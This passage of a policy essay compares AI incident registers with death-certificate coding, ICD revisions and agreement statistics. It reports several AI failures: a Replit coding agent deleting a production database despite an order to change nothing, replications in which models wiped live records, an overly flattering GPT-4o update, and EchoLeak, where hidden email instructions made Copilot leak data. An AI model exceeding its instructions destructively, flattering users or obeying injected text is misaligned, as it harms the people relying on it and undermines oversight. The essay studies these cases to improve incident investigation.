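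Tying incident reporting to the release of a new model is more promising, because companies badly want to release models. SB 53 already requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it releases the model. Legislators could require this report to list every incident since the previous release. But currently the company publishes the report on its own website and needs nobody's approval to release the model. Incidents would also be reported late if they involved models that a company uses internally for months, as OpenAI was doing with one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

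The rules for self-driving cars come closer, because California requires a company to have a permit to run them without a driver. The state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the 2023 crash, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension stopped the cars immediately, long before the federal penalty. But a company does not need a new permit after each crash, so failing to report one does not by itself keep its cars off the road.

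California's November recommendations would let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. If the company then had to file a full account of the failure to get permission to restart the model, that permission would work much like a burial permit. But it would produce reports only of failures the state already knew about, whereas the burial permit led to the registration of deaths that no official had heard of.

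## Whether AI failures have causes that can be named consistently

Even if a law makes companies state why their systems failed, and they do so honestly, analysts can compare the answers only if two people who examine the same failure name the same cause. Critics of a common list of causes doubt that they would. AI failures tend to have several causes, as the GMF trial's average of 3.8 technical causes per incident suggests, and picking one looks arbitrary. But most deaths also have several causes, and statisticians pick one by convention.

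### How officials choose one cause of death

On the modern medical certificate, designed by the World Health Organization (WHO), the doctor records the chain of events that led to death. The top line gives the condition that led directly to death. Each line below gives the cause of the condition above it, so the lowest completed line should give the start of the chain. A separate part lists conditions that contributed but were not in the chain, such as diabetes in somebody who died of pneumonia after a fall.

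A coder selects the underlying cause from these lines. The WHO defines it as the disease or injury that started the train of events leading directly to death or, for an accident or violence, the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. The coder selects the condition on the lowest line if it could have caused everything above it. Otherwise, the coder looks for another sequence that ends in the condition on the top line and selects the condition that started it. Further rules can override the result. For example, if the chain starts with something as vague as "old age", the coder sets it aside and selects again.

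Under these rules, the death of Mary Brown of Salem, whose specimen certificate listed measles and then pneumonia, would count as a measles death. The committee of 1847 had not settled which disease to count. A doctor could reasonably say that pneumonia killed her, but the WHO counts the disease that started the chain because preventing measles would also have prevented the pneumonia.

Computers now do most of this work. American statisticians have used a program for it since 1968, and many other countries use one called Iris. The programs use tables that list which conditions can cause which others, so two offices with the same certificate and tables get the same answer. The doctor makes most of the judgements when deciding what to write on the certificate and in which order.

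### How often the certificates are wrong

Doctors often record the wrong cause of death. Kircher, Nelson and Burdo (1985), in *The Autopsy as a Measure of Accuracy of the Death Certificate*, compared 272 randomly selected autopsy reports from Connecticut with the certificates for the same deaths. In 29 per cent of cases, the autopsy put the death in a different major category of disease from the certificate. In another 26 per cent, the certificate had the right category but the wrong specific disease. Doctors tend to ask for autopsies when a death puzzles them, so the error rate for all deaths is probably lower.

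Lloyd-Jones, Martin and colleagues (1998) avoided this problem in *Accuracy of Death Certificates for Coding Coronary Heart Disease as the Cause of Death*. They used the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town for decades. A panel of physicians had reviewed the records of 2,683 people who died, whether or not there was an autopsy. The panel attributed 758 of the deaths to coronary heart disease, while the certificates listed it as the cause of 942, or 24 per cent more. Among people aged 85 or over, the number on the certificates was more than twice the panel's.

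The panel could not determine a cause for 242 of the deaths, but the certificates listed coronary heart disease as the cause for about half of these. Doctors who did not know the cause had apparently written a common and plausible one, much as the Massachusetts clerks had written "consumption".

Countries use cause-of-death statistics to plan their health services even though some death certificates are wrong, so a register of AI failures doesn't need to record every cause correctly to be worth keeping. But health officials know roughly how inaccurate the certificates are, and for which diseases, because people can check them against other evidence.

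### What a pathologist can check

A doctor's stated cause of death can be checked because diseases recur in similar bodies. A pathologist who never met the patient can examine the tissue and compare it with thousands of earlier cases, without relying on the doctor's account.

AI systems change much faster than bodies do, and the evidence usually belongs to the company that made them. By the time an outsider asks about a failure, the company may have replaced the version that failed. Sometimes even the company isn't sure what caused the failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the company could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together.

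In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe the closest equivalent to an autopsy for AI failures. They treat a report of an AI agent's failure as a claim that some feature of the agent's surroundings, the "hazard", caused the harm. They build two offline copies of the situation, one with the hazard and one without, and run agents in both. If the agents do harm much more often in the copy with the hazard, the hazard named in the report is probably a real cause.

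One case is the Replit incident of July 2025, in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The report attributed the deletion to a development setup that shared its database with the live site. In a copy of that setup, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. In the control, where the tests used a temporary database, the models left the records alone in all 15 sessions.

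Across 108 such replications, five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent of sessions without it. This difference is good evidence that outsiders can identify and test the causes of at least some AI failures, even without the company's logs.

Reproducing a failure is weaker evidence than an autopsy, because it shows that the hazard can produce the harm but not that it did so in the original incident. The result also depends on the model. In 60 more runs of the Replit case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the records. Wang and colleagues could reproduce 23 of the reported failures only with older or weaker models, including a mistaken $441,000 transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet. A cause that was common in 2025 may therefore have almost disappeared by 2026, and a register would have to record the exact model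 for its causes to be informative.

Two replications of the same event can also give different results. Another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first replications, and only six of the new versions matched the old ones on whether the harm recurred. The overall rates of harm were almost the same, so this method may be more reliable for a group of incidents than for any single one.

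### The Cruise crash under four schemes

The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a good test of whether causes can be named consistently, because its facts are now unusually well known. Cruise at first reported the crash without saying that its car had dragged a pedestrian. It filed a recall report with NHTSA in November 2023. In January 2024 it published the report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

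A woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan drove off. The Cruise car braked, hit her at about 19 miles an hour and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was supposed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it moved off again, dragging the woman underneath. Exponent found that a side camera had shown her legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not track them.

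She survived, but if she had died of the injuries from the dragging, a coder applying the WHO's rule would have traced them back to the Cruise car's impact and then to the Nissan's. The underlying cause would be a traffic collision between a pedestrian and a car, which has the same code whether a person or a computer is driving. A register of AI failures that copied the rule exactly would omit the AI system's part in the event.

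GMF would let an annotator enter both the misread impact and the failure to track the woman's legs, because Pittaras and McGregor leave their list of labels open. From the first news stories alone, the annotator could have marked such causes "potential" at best. After the recall report, the annotator would mark the misread impact "known".

MIT's causal taxonomy first requires choosing whether a human or an AI was responsible. Either answer is defensible here, because the Nissan's driver started the sequence and the Cruise car's software prolonged it. The other two answers, "unintentional" and "post-deployment", are easy to choose but would fit almost any crash.

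A reporter using the OECD's form could fairly tick "direct cause" for the dragging, "failure to act" for not noticing the woman, and perhaps "human error" for the Nissan's driver.

| Scheme | Cause of the woman's injuries as a whole | Cause of the dragging alone |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's underlying-cause rule | The Nissan's collision with her | The misread impact, if coders treat the dragging as a separate event |
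| GMF | Misread impact; untracked legs | The same |
| MIT's causal taxonomy | Human or AI; unintentional; post-deployment | AI; unintentional; post-deployment |
| OECD's causality field | Direct cause, failure to act and human error | Direct cause and failure to act |

Much of the disagreement disappears when everyone describes the same event. Under all four schemes, the cause of the dragging is the car's software, but the schemes divide between the software and the other driver as the cause of the woman's injuries as a whole. People who seem to disagree about the cause of an AI failure may therefore agree about the facts but have different events in mind.

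Investigators may also stop at different points in the causal chain. The WHO's rule traces a death back to a disease or an accident and stops there, so a coder never has to ask why the Nissan's driver failed to stop. AI has no such convention. For the Cruise car, one investigator could stop at the misread impact, another at the engineers' decision that a car should clear the road after a side impact, and a third at the managers' approval of the testing. None of them would be wrong, but their answers could not be meaningfully counted together in a table.

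### Rival rules for choosing one cause

Researchers who classify AI failures have written their own rules for choosing which cause to record. Wang and colleagues choose the cause closest to the agent's decision. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 incidents that involved children, uses the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), which classifies breakdowns in a Microsoft service that runs AI models, uses whichever cause comes first in the incident summary.

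The first two rules place the cause near the end of the chain of events, whereas the WHO's rule places it at the start. The result of applying the Microsoft rule depends on who writes the summary. An engineer might begin an account of the Cruise crash with the side-impact error, while a police officer would begin with the Nissan.

A rule can also be hard to apply to a particular case. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a failure of the system's reliability. They also wrote that the detector's error was ordinary, and that the incident was severe because the procedure did not require anyone to confirm the alert before the police responded. By their own rule, the missing check is at least as strong a candidate for the cause.

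The death certificate suggests a way round this, because it records the whole chain in order and somebody else applies the rule afterwards. An AI form could have one line for each step, and whoever compiles the table could apply the rule. A compiler interested in AI could then take the first failure of the AI system in the chain, which for the Cruise crash is probably the misread impact. A critic might put it earlier and argue that the car should have slowed when a pedestrian was in the next lane. If the rule turned out badly, the compiler could apply another to the same records.

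The compiler would still need specific names to put on the lines. The reporting forms lack a short nomenclature, and the closest thing to one so far is the list of root causes that Wang and colleagues gave their labellers. It has nine names for failures in which the agent made a harmful decision, each with a one-line definition. "Wrong target", for example, means the agent acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount. "Unchecked authority" means it took a high-impact step for which a human process would have required confirmation. Labellers may use this name only when no other fits.

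Even these names overlap. The Replit agent broke an explicit order ("instruction disregard") and also acted on the wrong database. A third possible cause is the shared database that the replication tested, which was a fault in how people had set up the project.

### How to measure agreement

The usual measure of whether two people sort things alike is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether AI models follow their developers' written rules, gives the standard formula:

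κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people read 100 incident reports and decide whether a human or an AI system was the main cause. Both answer "AI" for 60 reports and "human" for 20. They disagree on the other 20, and each answers "AI" for ten of those. Their observed agreement, p_o, is therefore 0.80. Each answers "AI" 70 times and "human" 30 times, so by chance both would answer "AI" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and "human" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", those up to 0.80 "substantial",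 and higher values "almost perfect".

Kappa can be misleading when nearly every case gets the same label. Suppose the same two people read 100 reports and decide whether each failure came before or after the system's release. Both answer "after" for 90 reports, and each answers "before" for five that the other calls "after". They agree 90 per cent of the time, but chance alone would give 90.5 per cent, so kappa is slightly below zero. The annotators in *SpecEval* had low kappas because most of the answers they judged followed the rules. MIT's timing label would have the same problem, since it is "post-deployment" for nearly all incidents.

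### How well people agree on causes

Very few researchers have measured whether people agree on the causes of AI failures. In one study inside a company, Ranganathan and colleagues sorted 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 into four categories of root cause: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. They had internal logs and the engineers' reviews of each incident. When they relabelled a random 31 of the incidents, the old and new labels agreed with a kappa of 0.89.

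Jiao and colleagues worked from public sources such as news stories and court filings. Two researchers coded the incidents independently. On a random sample of 150, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67 on the failure mode and 0.73 on the type of harm. The usual standard for firm conclusions is 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call all their findings about failure modes provisional. The two coders disagreed most over boundaries between categories, such as improper use and malicious use.

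*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on faults in how companies test and monitor AI systems, reports perfect agreement between its author and an engineer at Meta on how to classify 20 incidents. The engineer worked from descriptions of the incidents and definitions of six classes. The sample is small, and the descriptions may have made the task easy. In a borderline case about a Waymo car and poor lighting, both chose a gap in the test data because the description gave that as the cause. Their agreement doesn't show that the description was right.

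Researchers can compare language models' labels in the same way. Wang and colleagues had two models label every incident and a third, GPT-5.6-luna, settle their disagreements. They then had GPT-5.6-luna label 72 of the incidents again without seeing the earlier labels. Its root cause matched the earlier one for 55 of them (kappa = 0.70). The two sets of labels were not fully independent, because GPT-5.6-luna had helped to decide the earlier ones.

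| Study | Who labelled | Evidence | Agreement on causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Microsoft engineers | Internal logs and reviews | Kappa 0.89, 31 incidents, 4 categories |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two researchers | Public reports | Alpha 0.67, 150 incidents |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | The author and an outside engineer | Written descriptions | 20 out of 20, 6 classes |
| Wang and colleagues | Language models | Summaries of public reports | Kappa 0.70, 72 incidents |

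The Microsoft engineers had an easier task than people classifying incidents from newspaper reports, so their access to logs may not be the only reason they agreed more. Their categories mostly record which part of the service broke, and about 60 per cent of the incidents fell into one category, the inference engine. The largest group within that category was timeouts, in which the system took too long to answer, and a timeout is closer to a symptom than to a cause. Their incidents were also mostly outages, and a server that returns an error is easier to diagnose than a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice.

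Still, these figures are too high for anyone to maintain that AI failures have no nameable causes. Two researchers working only from public reports agreed well above chance. Nobody has published a test in which human labellers apply a longer list of specific names, working independently from full logs, so it is unknown whether people would agree when using one.

### Language models as coders

The AI Incident Database has too many reports to classify by hand, so language models increasingly do the work, and they have improved at it quickly. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged the same five incidents, and their tags overlapped by an average of 0.71, on a scale where 1 means identical tags. ChatGPT's tags overlapped with theirs by only about 0.55.

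By 2026 the better models were matching people at classifying incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two experts on ten incidents. On MIT's causal taxonomy, every model agreed with the experts' final labels more often than the experts had at first agreed with each other. Causes were the easiest part for the models, but the taxonomy has only three broad questions, and one of them nearly always has the same answer, so this is a weak test.

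The experts agreed less about severity. Their weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones, was only 0.31 for how bad the harm was and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the level of risk. After the researchers clarified their instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on everything.

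However, they had revised the instructions using the same ten incidents they used for the final comparison, so the result may not hold for other incidents. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) has the same weakness. In that study, a model identified which work tasks an incident involved, and its kappa against the researchers rose from 0.76 to 0.97 after they refined the prompt on the same 100 incidents. The MIT team plans to keep some incidents back for a fairer test.

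Mengesha and colleagues set a different task, deciding whether an incident matched a precise description, such as an injury caused by a self-driving car. People agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.56 on that topic and 0.68 on chatbots and self-harm. The model agreed with the people at 0.69 and 0.81, respectively. Only three or four people took part for each topic, so the model's higher agreement could be due to chance. The only moderate agreement among people is more surprising, because they were judging whether an incident fitted a description, not what caused it.

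A language model can sort incidents accurately into most categories and still do very badly with one. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents, most of them software flaws, into 20 security risks, and people checked samples of the results. The models were right 93 per cent of the time when they chose "prompt injection", in which hidden instructions hijack a system, but only 13 per cent of the time when they chose weaknesses in "vectors and embeddings", the numerical form in which AI systems store text.

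When the models chose the label for exposure of a system's hidden instructions, they were right only 31 per cent of the time, and they often confused it with prompt injection. Attackers frequently expose the instructions in order to write a better injection. In those cases both labels are true, and the classifier has to choose between two steps in the same attack, a problem familiar to anyone who has filled in a death certificate.

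The programs that code death certificates don't face this difficulty to the same degree, because a doctor has already put the conditions in order. These programs also give the same answer every time they code the same certificate. In the MIT AI Risk Repository pilot, Opus 4.6 repeated its classification 94 per cent of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69 per cent. If a regulator compiled yearly totals with a model as inconsistent as Haiku 4.5, some of the year-to-year change would come from the model rather than the incidents. Recording which model chose each label would at least let someone check for this.

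### The records an investigator needs

Better coders can't recover facts that the reports leave out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, sets out what information an investigator would need to find the cause of an agent's failure. Like the death certificate, its scheme traces a chain of causes. The chain begins with system factors, such as the training data, the developer's standing instructions or the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are the conditions of the particular task, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Together these lead to what the paper calls a cognitive error, the last link before the harm. The agent may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, make a bad decision or carry out a good one badly.

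They do not claim that AI agents think as people do. The categories are meant to suggest explanations that an investigator can test, and each test needs particular records:

- activity logs: what the agent received, its written reasoning and what it did
- system documents: the exact version, a list of recent changes and, for serious cases, access to the model itself
- tool records: which tools the agent could use, what it did with them and what errors they returned

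EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, meant that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send out confidential data. From public information, an investigator can tell that the filters failed and that the email contained the trigger, but not whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a request from its user or recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. The first would be an error of understanding and the second an error of decision, and they might need different repairs. The logs and the model's written reasoning could help to show which error occurred, although Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

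Coarse records can also make different failures look the same. Two accidents may involve the same model of self-driving car and similar injuries, even though one car braked for no reason and the other misread a stop sign. Without the logs, investigators would record both as collisions caused by unfamiliar conditions.

*The Agent Incident Registry*, published in September 2026, shows how much information about AI failures is missing from the public record. Its compulsory fields cover how the trouble began, what the agent could do and whether any safeguard worked. The agent's access to tools is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the sources do not show whether a safeguard worked. The way the trouble began is marked "other" in 113 records (23 per cent). By comparison, fewer than 2 per cent of deaths in Massachusetts after 1879 had an "unknown" cause.

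The registry reports no kappa, the usual measure of agreement between labellers. One person assigned the labels and a second checked them all, but the second could see the first's choices, so their agreement would have meant little. Instead, the curators flagged 113 records where it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. Of the records where they decided the agent had acted, 33 per cent involved real harm, though that figure could range from 27 to 42 per cent depending on how the debatable cases are decided. A range like this is more useful than a single figure because it shows how much the doubtful cases affect the result.

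A legal duty could fill many of the gaps, since a company usually knows which tools its agent could use. The duty would have to take effect quickly, though. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored. An investigator who learned of a failure two months later might find that the company no longer had the evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep full logs for an initial period, and for longer if somebody reports an incident. When an agent does riskier work, such as handling money, they recommend a longer period from the start.

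## Changing the list without losing comparison over time

Massachusetts recorded 18 deaths from kidney disease in 1850 and 1,273 in 1890, more than a thirtyfold rise relative to the population. The physician Samuel Abbott discussed the rise in *The Necessity of a Revision of the Classification and Nomenclature*, a paper he read to the Massachusetts Medical Society in June 1892. He attributed it to better medical education and more accurate diagnosis, and did not think the disease itself had become so much more common.

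A list of causes has to change as medicine does, but each change can look like a change in what people die of.

### The Massachusetts list in 1892

The state had copied its list almost exactly from England's in 1855, and by 1892 parts of it were badly out of date. Diphtheria did not appear in the returns until 1858, although ancient Greek physicians had described it. Tuberculosis, the deadliest disease in the state, was still classed as a "constitutional" disease, following the medical opinion of fifty years earlier. Abbott thought it belonged with the infectious diseases. Moving it would have sharply raised the total for infectious diseases without any real increase in infection, but readers could have allowed for this because tuberculosis had its own line.

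"Cephalitis" was harder to deal with. Abbott could not say what the term meant, and he thought the state used it for any death from brain disease that fitted nowhere else. The state attributed more than 6,000 deaths to it in the five years to 1890, over 2 per cent of the total.

Over the same period, unknown and ill-defined causes fell from 5.7 per cent of deaths in 1868 to 1.2 per cent in 1890, which Abbott considered a very great improvement. It probably was, but by then the state was recording more deaths under "cephalitis" than under all the causes it admitted were ill-defined. A small "other" category in an AI register would be equally weak evidence that the remaining categories were precise.

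Changes in what doctors wrote could also make the records more accurate in some ways and less accurate in others. Recorded deaths from heart disease rose from 352 in 1850 to 3,417 in 1890, a nearly fivefold increase relative to the population. Part of the rise came from better certificates, since doctors who had once written "dropsy", a swelling caused by fluid, now more often named the disease behind it. But in the 1880s "heart failure" had also become a common entry for people whose hearts were sound. *‘A confession of ignorance’*, a study of Scottish deaths from 1855 to 1949, suggests that doctors there similarly relabelled deaths from "old age" as other causes, particularly diseases of the circulation.

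Abbott wanted the profession to agree on changes to the list from time to time. He also wanted a medical authority in each district to send defective certificates from small towns back to the people who had signed them. English officials were already sending several thousand queries a year about defective certificates.

### The words doctors wrote

In *Grammars of Death*, Anderton and Leonard (2004) studied the original death entries from two Massachusetts towns in selected years from 1850 to 1912. They found that the classes of the modern International Classification of Diseases (ICD) were more stable over time than the doctors' own words, but potentially less informative. Doctors added far more detail to their entries in the late nineteenth century, and social biases affected whose deaths they described more fully.

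*Diagnostic Prescriptions* (2009), a study of Holyoke and Northampton over the same period, found that doctors used many of the same disease terms but applied them differently. The international list of 1900 came with instructions on terms that American doctors were thought to misuse, including "inanition" (wasting from lack of nourishment). The effect on the two towns' records was "modest at best".

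From 1861, whoever certified a death in Norway had to choose from 122 causes, and the entries became uniform, according to *From Deathbed to Database Using ICD10h* (Reid, Garrett and colleagues, 2026). Scottish officials only recommended terms, and doctors went on using their own. The Norwegian entries must have been much easier to add up, but if the 1861 list grouped two diseases under one cause, nobody can separate them now from the register alone.

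American attempts at a standard vocabulary mostly failed. The American Medical Association published a new nomenclature in 1872 but soon gave up the work. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) explains in its *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death* that the people who registered deaths instead found ways to cope with whatever doctors wrote.

Modern death statistics are comparable mainly because trained coders, and later computers, apply the same rules to whatever wording doctors use. This weakens the case for making AI companies use fixed terms, but some of the case remains because coders cannot recover a fact that a doctor left out.

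### Bertillon's list and the ten-year revision

The French statistician Jacques Bertillon drew up the original international list. The International Statistical Institute adopted it in 1893, and the United States began using it for deaths in 1900. American health officials had already recommended revising it every ten years.

Delegates of twenty governments signed an agreement on the second revision in Paris in July 1909, and promised to recommend the new list to their governments for use from January 1910. The Americans had asked for the meeting a year early so that the list would be ready for the deaths of 1910, a census year. The delegates also set the next revision for 1919, and France would call that meeting unless someone made other arrangements. The Massachusetts list had gone 37 years without a set date for its next revision.

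The agreement did not require anyone to use the list. England did not sign, but its Registrar-General planned to move as close to the international system as he could without destroying "the valuable continuity of our records". He also warned that the change would need more staff and money. The Bureau of the Census' *International Classification of Causes of Sickness and Death* (1910), an American translation of the new list, quotes his report.

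The revised list had 189 titles, from typhoid fever to causes "not specified or ill-defined". The delegates nearly abolished the broad classes above these titles, because statisticians were finding them less and less useful. Abolishing the classes would have settled disputes such as Abbott's over tuberculosis.

France convened the revision conferences up to the fifth, and the World Health Organization (WHO) took over with the sixth in 1948. By then the list had begun to grow beyond Bertillon's 161 causes, and the tenth revision has 2,036 categories, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) in *International Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision* (1995). The WHO's constitution and Nomenclature Regulations also give it a firmer legal basis than the delegates of 1909 had, as the metadata organisation Dublin Core notes.

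### Coding the same deaths twice

A schedule tells statisticians when a break in the figures will come, but not how large it will be. To measure that, they take one year's certificates and code them under both the old list and the new one. The result for each cause is its comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths given to the cause under the new list / deaths given to it under the old list

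A ratio of 1 means the total for the cause did not change. A ratio of 0.8 means the new list assigns 20 per cent fewer deaths to the cause, although the deaths and the wording of the certificates are the same.

Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, classified the same deaths under both revisions when the United States moved to the tenth in 1999. They used 1,852,671 certificates from 1996, about 80 per cent of that year's deaths. Influenza and pneumonia accounted for 72,371 of these deaths under the ninth revision but only 50,526 under the tenth, so the ratio of the tenth-revision count to the ninth is 0.6982.

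Nearly all the missing deaths were from pneumonia. Under the tenth revision, coders treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions. If a certificate lists a stroke and pneumonia, the coder is now more likely to choose the stroke as the underlying cause.

Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell by 30.7 per cent, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, but most of the drop came from the change of list. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio, 0.6982, gives an estimate of 64,144 deaths under the new list. Compared with that estimate, deaths fell by about 0.7 per cent.

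Other causes moved for different reasons:

| Cause | Comparability ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders treat pneumonia as a consequence of more conditions |
| Falls | 0.8409 | Coders no longer assume that an unexplained fracture came from a fall |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | Gains and losses almost cancel out |
| Kidney disease | 1.2320 | End-stage renal disease joined the group |
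| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Deaths certified as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" joined the group |

Alzheimer's disease had not been among the ten leading causes of death in 1996. Under the new list it was eighth.

A ratio can be near 1 even when many deaths move into and out of a category, as happened with cancer. A ratio can also go out of date quickly. Deaths that the old list put under presenile dementia rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998, and the new list moves most of these to Alzheimer's disease. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio for Alzheimer's would have been at least 1.69 with certificates from 1998, and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 with those from 1999.

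Double coding would not have solved Abbott's problem with kidney disease. If a doctor in 1850 wrote "dropsy" for a patient whose kidneys had failed, a coder using either list would find only "dropsy" on the certificate. The ratio corrects for changes in the list and the coding rules, but not for changes in what doctors recognise or choose to write.

### Keeping the original words

Reid and colleagues covered a longer period, with Scottish records from 1855 to 1973. No single list suits both ends of that period, so they gave each term its own code and left the grouping until later. To do this, they added more than 3,500 codes for old terms to those of the tenth revision.

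The rule is to code the word on the certificate rather than its suspected meaning. "Teething" was the recorded cause of 4,400 of the 53,157 infant deaths in England and Wales in 1851. Historians generally suspect that many of these babies had diarrhoea, but "teething" has its own code alongside the modern code for teething. A researcher can then group it with diarrhoea for the 1850s and in a different group for a later period. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the researcher can change the grouping without rereading the certificates.

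Some terms for a cause of death can be classified only with other facts from the record. In two Scottish places, 61 per cent of deaths from "debility" were of people aged 60 or over, and 25 per cent were of babies under one. Reid and colleagues assign the babies' deaths to causes around birth, those of people aged 70 or over to old age, and the rest to ill-defined causes. They can do this because the clerks recorded age as well as cause.

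The Scottish project has about 8.3 million deaths, too many to code by hand. Coders worked through 92,222 distinct entries, and a program matched most of the others to these. A statistical method coded the small share that the program could not match. It associated the phrase "of the" with cancer, because so many cancer entries contained it, and so it coded some entries beginning "scald of the" as cancer. The researchers discovered the mistake when they compared their totals with the government's published tables and found too many cancer deaths.

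### A list that fills up with "other"

AI categories go out of date much faster than disease categories do. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of methods designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But they add that revising the taxonomy continually would make one year's figures hard to compare with the next.

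Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. If regulators had adopted a list of methods in 2016 and revised it every ten years, as Bertillon's successors meant to do, the list would have had no line for transformers until 2026. Medical revisions have also fallen behind schedule. The United States adopted the tenth revision twenty years after the ninth, and a team of American specialists needed more than seven years to put it into effect. The WHO has since begun updating its list continuously between revisions, which would suit AI better.

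A list of AI harms should need fewer changes than a list of AI methods, because people will still lose money, be injured or be wrongly arrested when the transformer is obsolete. A regulator could use harms to track long-term trends and let engineers revise the technical categories often. But steadier categories may also be less informative, as Anderton and Leonard found with disease classes. For example, an engineer can't tell what to repair from a rise in financial losses alone.

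### What double coding would need

Suppose a regulator sorts 1,000 incidents from one year twice, first under an old list of methods and then under a new one. The old list puts 150 under image recognition and 700 under "other". The new list puts 120 under image recognition and 600 under transformers. The ratio for image recognition is 120 / 150, or 0.8, and the regulator can use it to adjust earlier totals. The old list has no category for transformers, so their ratio would be 600 / 0, which is undefined. To count the transformer incidents in earlier years, the regulator would have to re-sort the original reports.

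That is possible only if somebody has kept the original reports. A register that stores only ticked boxes would be in the same position as Norway's. Even full reports have limits, because a news story from 2018 may mention only "an algorithm", which is too little for anyone applying a later list to tell whether the system was a transformer.

The regulator should also record with each label the version of the list used and, if a language model did the sorting, the exact version of that model. The regulator should use the same model for both lists, because otherwise the ratio would combine the effect of the new list with that of the new model. If only the model changes, the regulator can run the old and new models on the same reports and calculate a ratio for that change.

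Classifying records under two lists should be less of an obstacle for AI incidents than it was for deaths. American coding programs rejected more than 450,000 of the 1996 certificates, and coders had dealt with only 13,703 of these by the time Anderson and colleagues published. The AI Incident Database has about 1,600 incidents. Every time somebody revised the categories, a language model could sort all of the incidents under the old and new lists, and people could check a large sample. This would also deal with ratios that go out of date, as the one for Alzheimer's did.

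Authority is harder to arrange, because the owner of an AI taxonomy can revise it but nobody can make the other databases adopt the change on the same date. The OECD comes closest to the role France played in 1909 because it can call governments together, but its reporting framework is only a recommendation. Categories written into a statute are binding but harder to revise. Only the legislature can change California's four kinds of critical safety incident, and it has no fixed date for doing so.

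### How AI databases handle a change

The AI Incident Database keeps the news reports behind each incident, so the language model that applies MIT's labels could classify old incidents as well as recent ones. The trends therefore have no break at the date the labels were adopted.

CSET's labels, which people apply by hand, do have a break. The first edition covered the whole database in 2021, but the framework that replaced it two years later covered only a small part. Paeth and colleagues describe the new framework as an illustration of what annotators can do, so CSET may never have meant it to cover everything. Still, anyone following CSET's categories over time would not have had a complete series after the revision.

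Until November 2024, the OECD's monitor used older machine-learning techniques to pick out AI incidents from the news. Now one language model, GPT-4o mini, removes stories that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, classifies each remaining event as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. A third model adds details such as the type of harm and its severity. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the organisation is now applying the new method to the older entries.

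Recoding the old entries is the right policy, and naming the models is good practice. But the OECD describes recoding only the incidents and hazards it had already collected. An event that the old method missed in 2022 may still be missing, while the new method might have caught a similar one in 2025. Death registration does not have this problem, because officials file a certificate whatever the cause, so a new list can be applied to every certificate. The OECD could estimate the effect by running the new method on a sample of the news stories that the old method rejected.

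Recoding also depends on what the monitor stored. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so most of its descriptions come from the earliest accounts. Early accounts of the Cruise crash would probably have left out that the car dragged the pedestrian.

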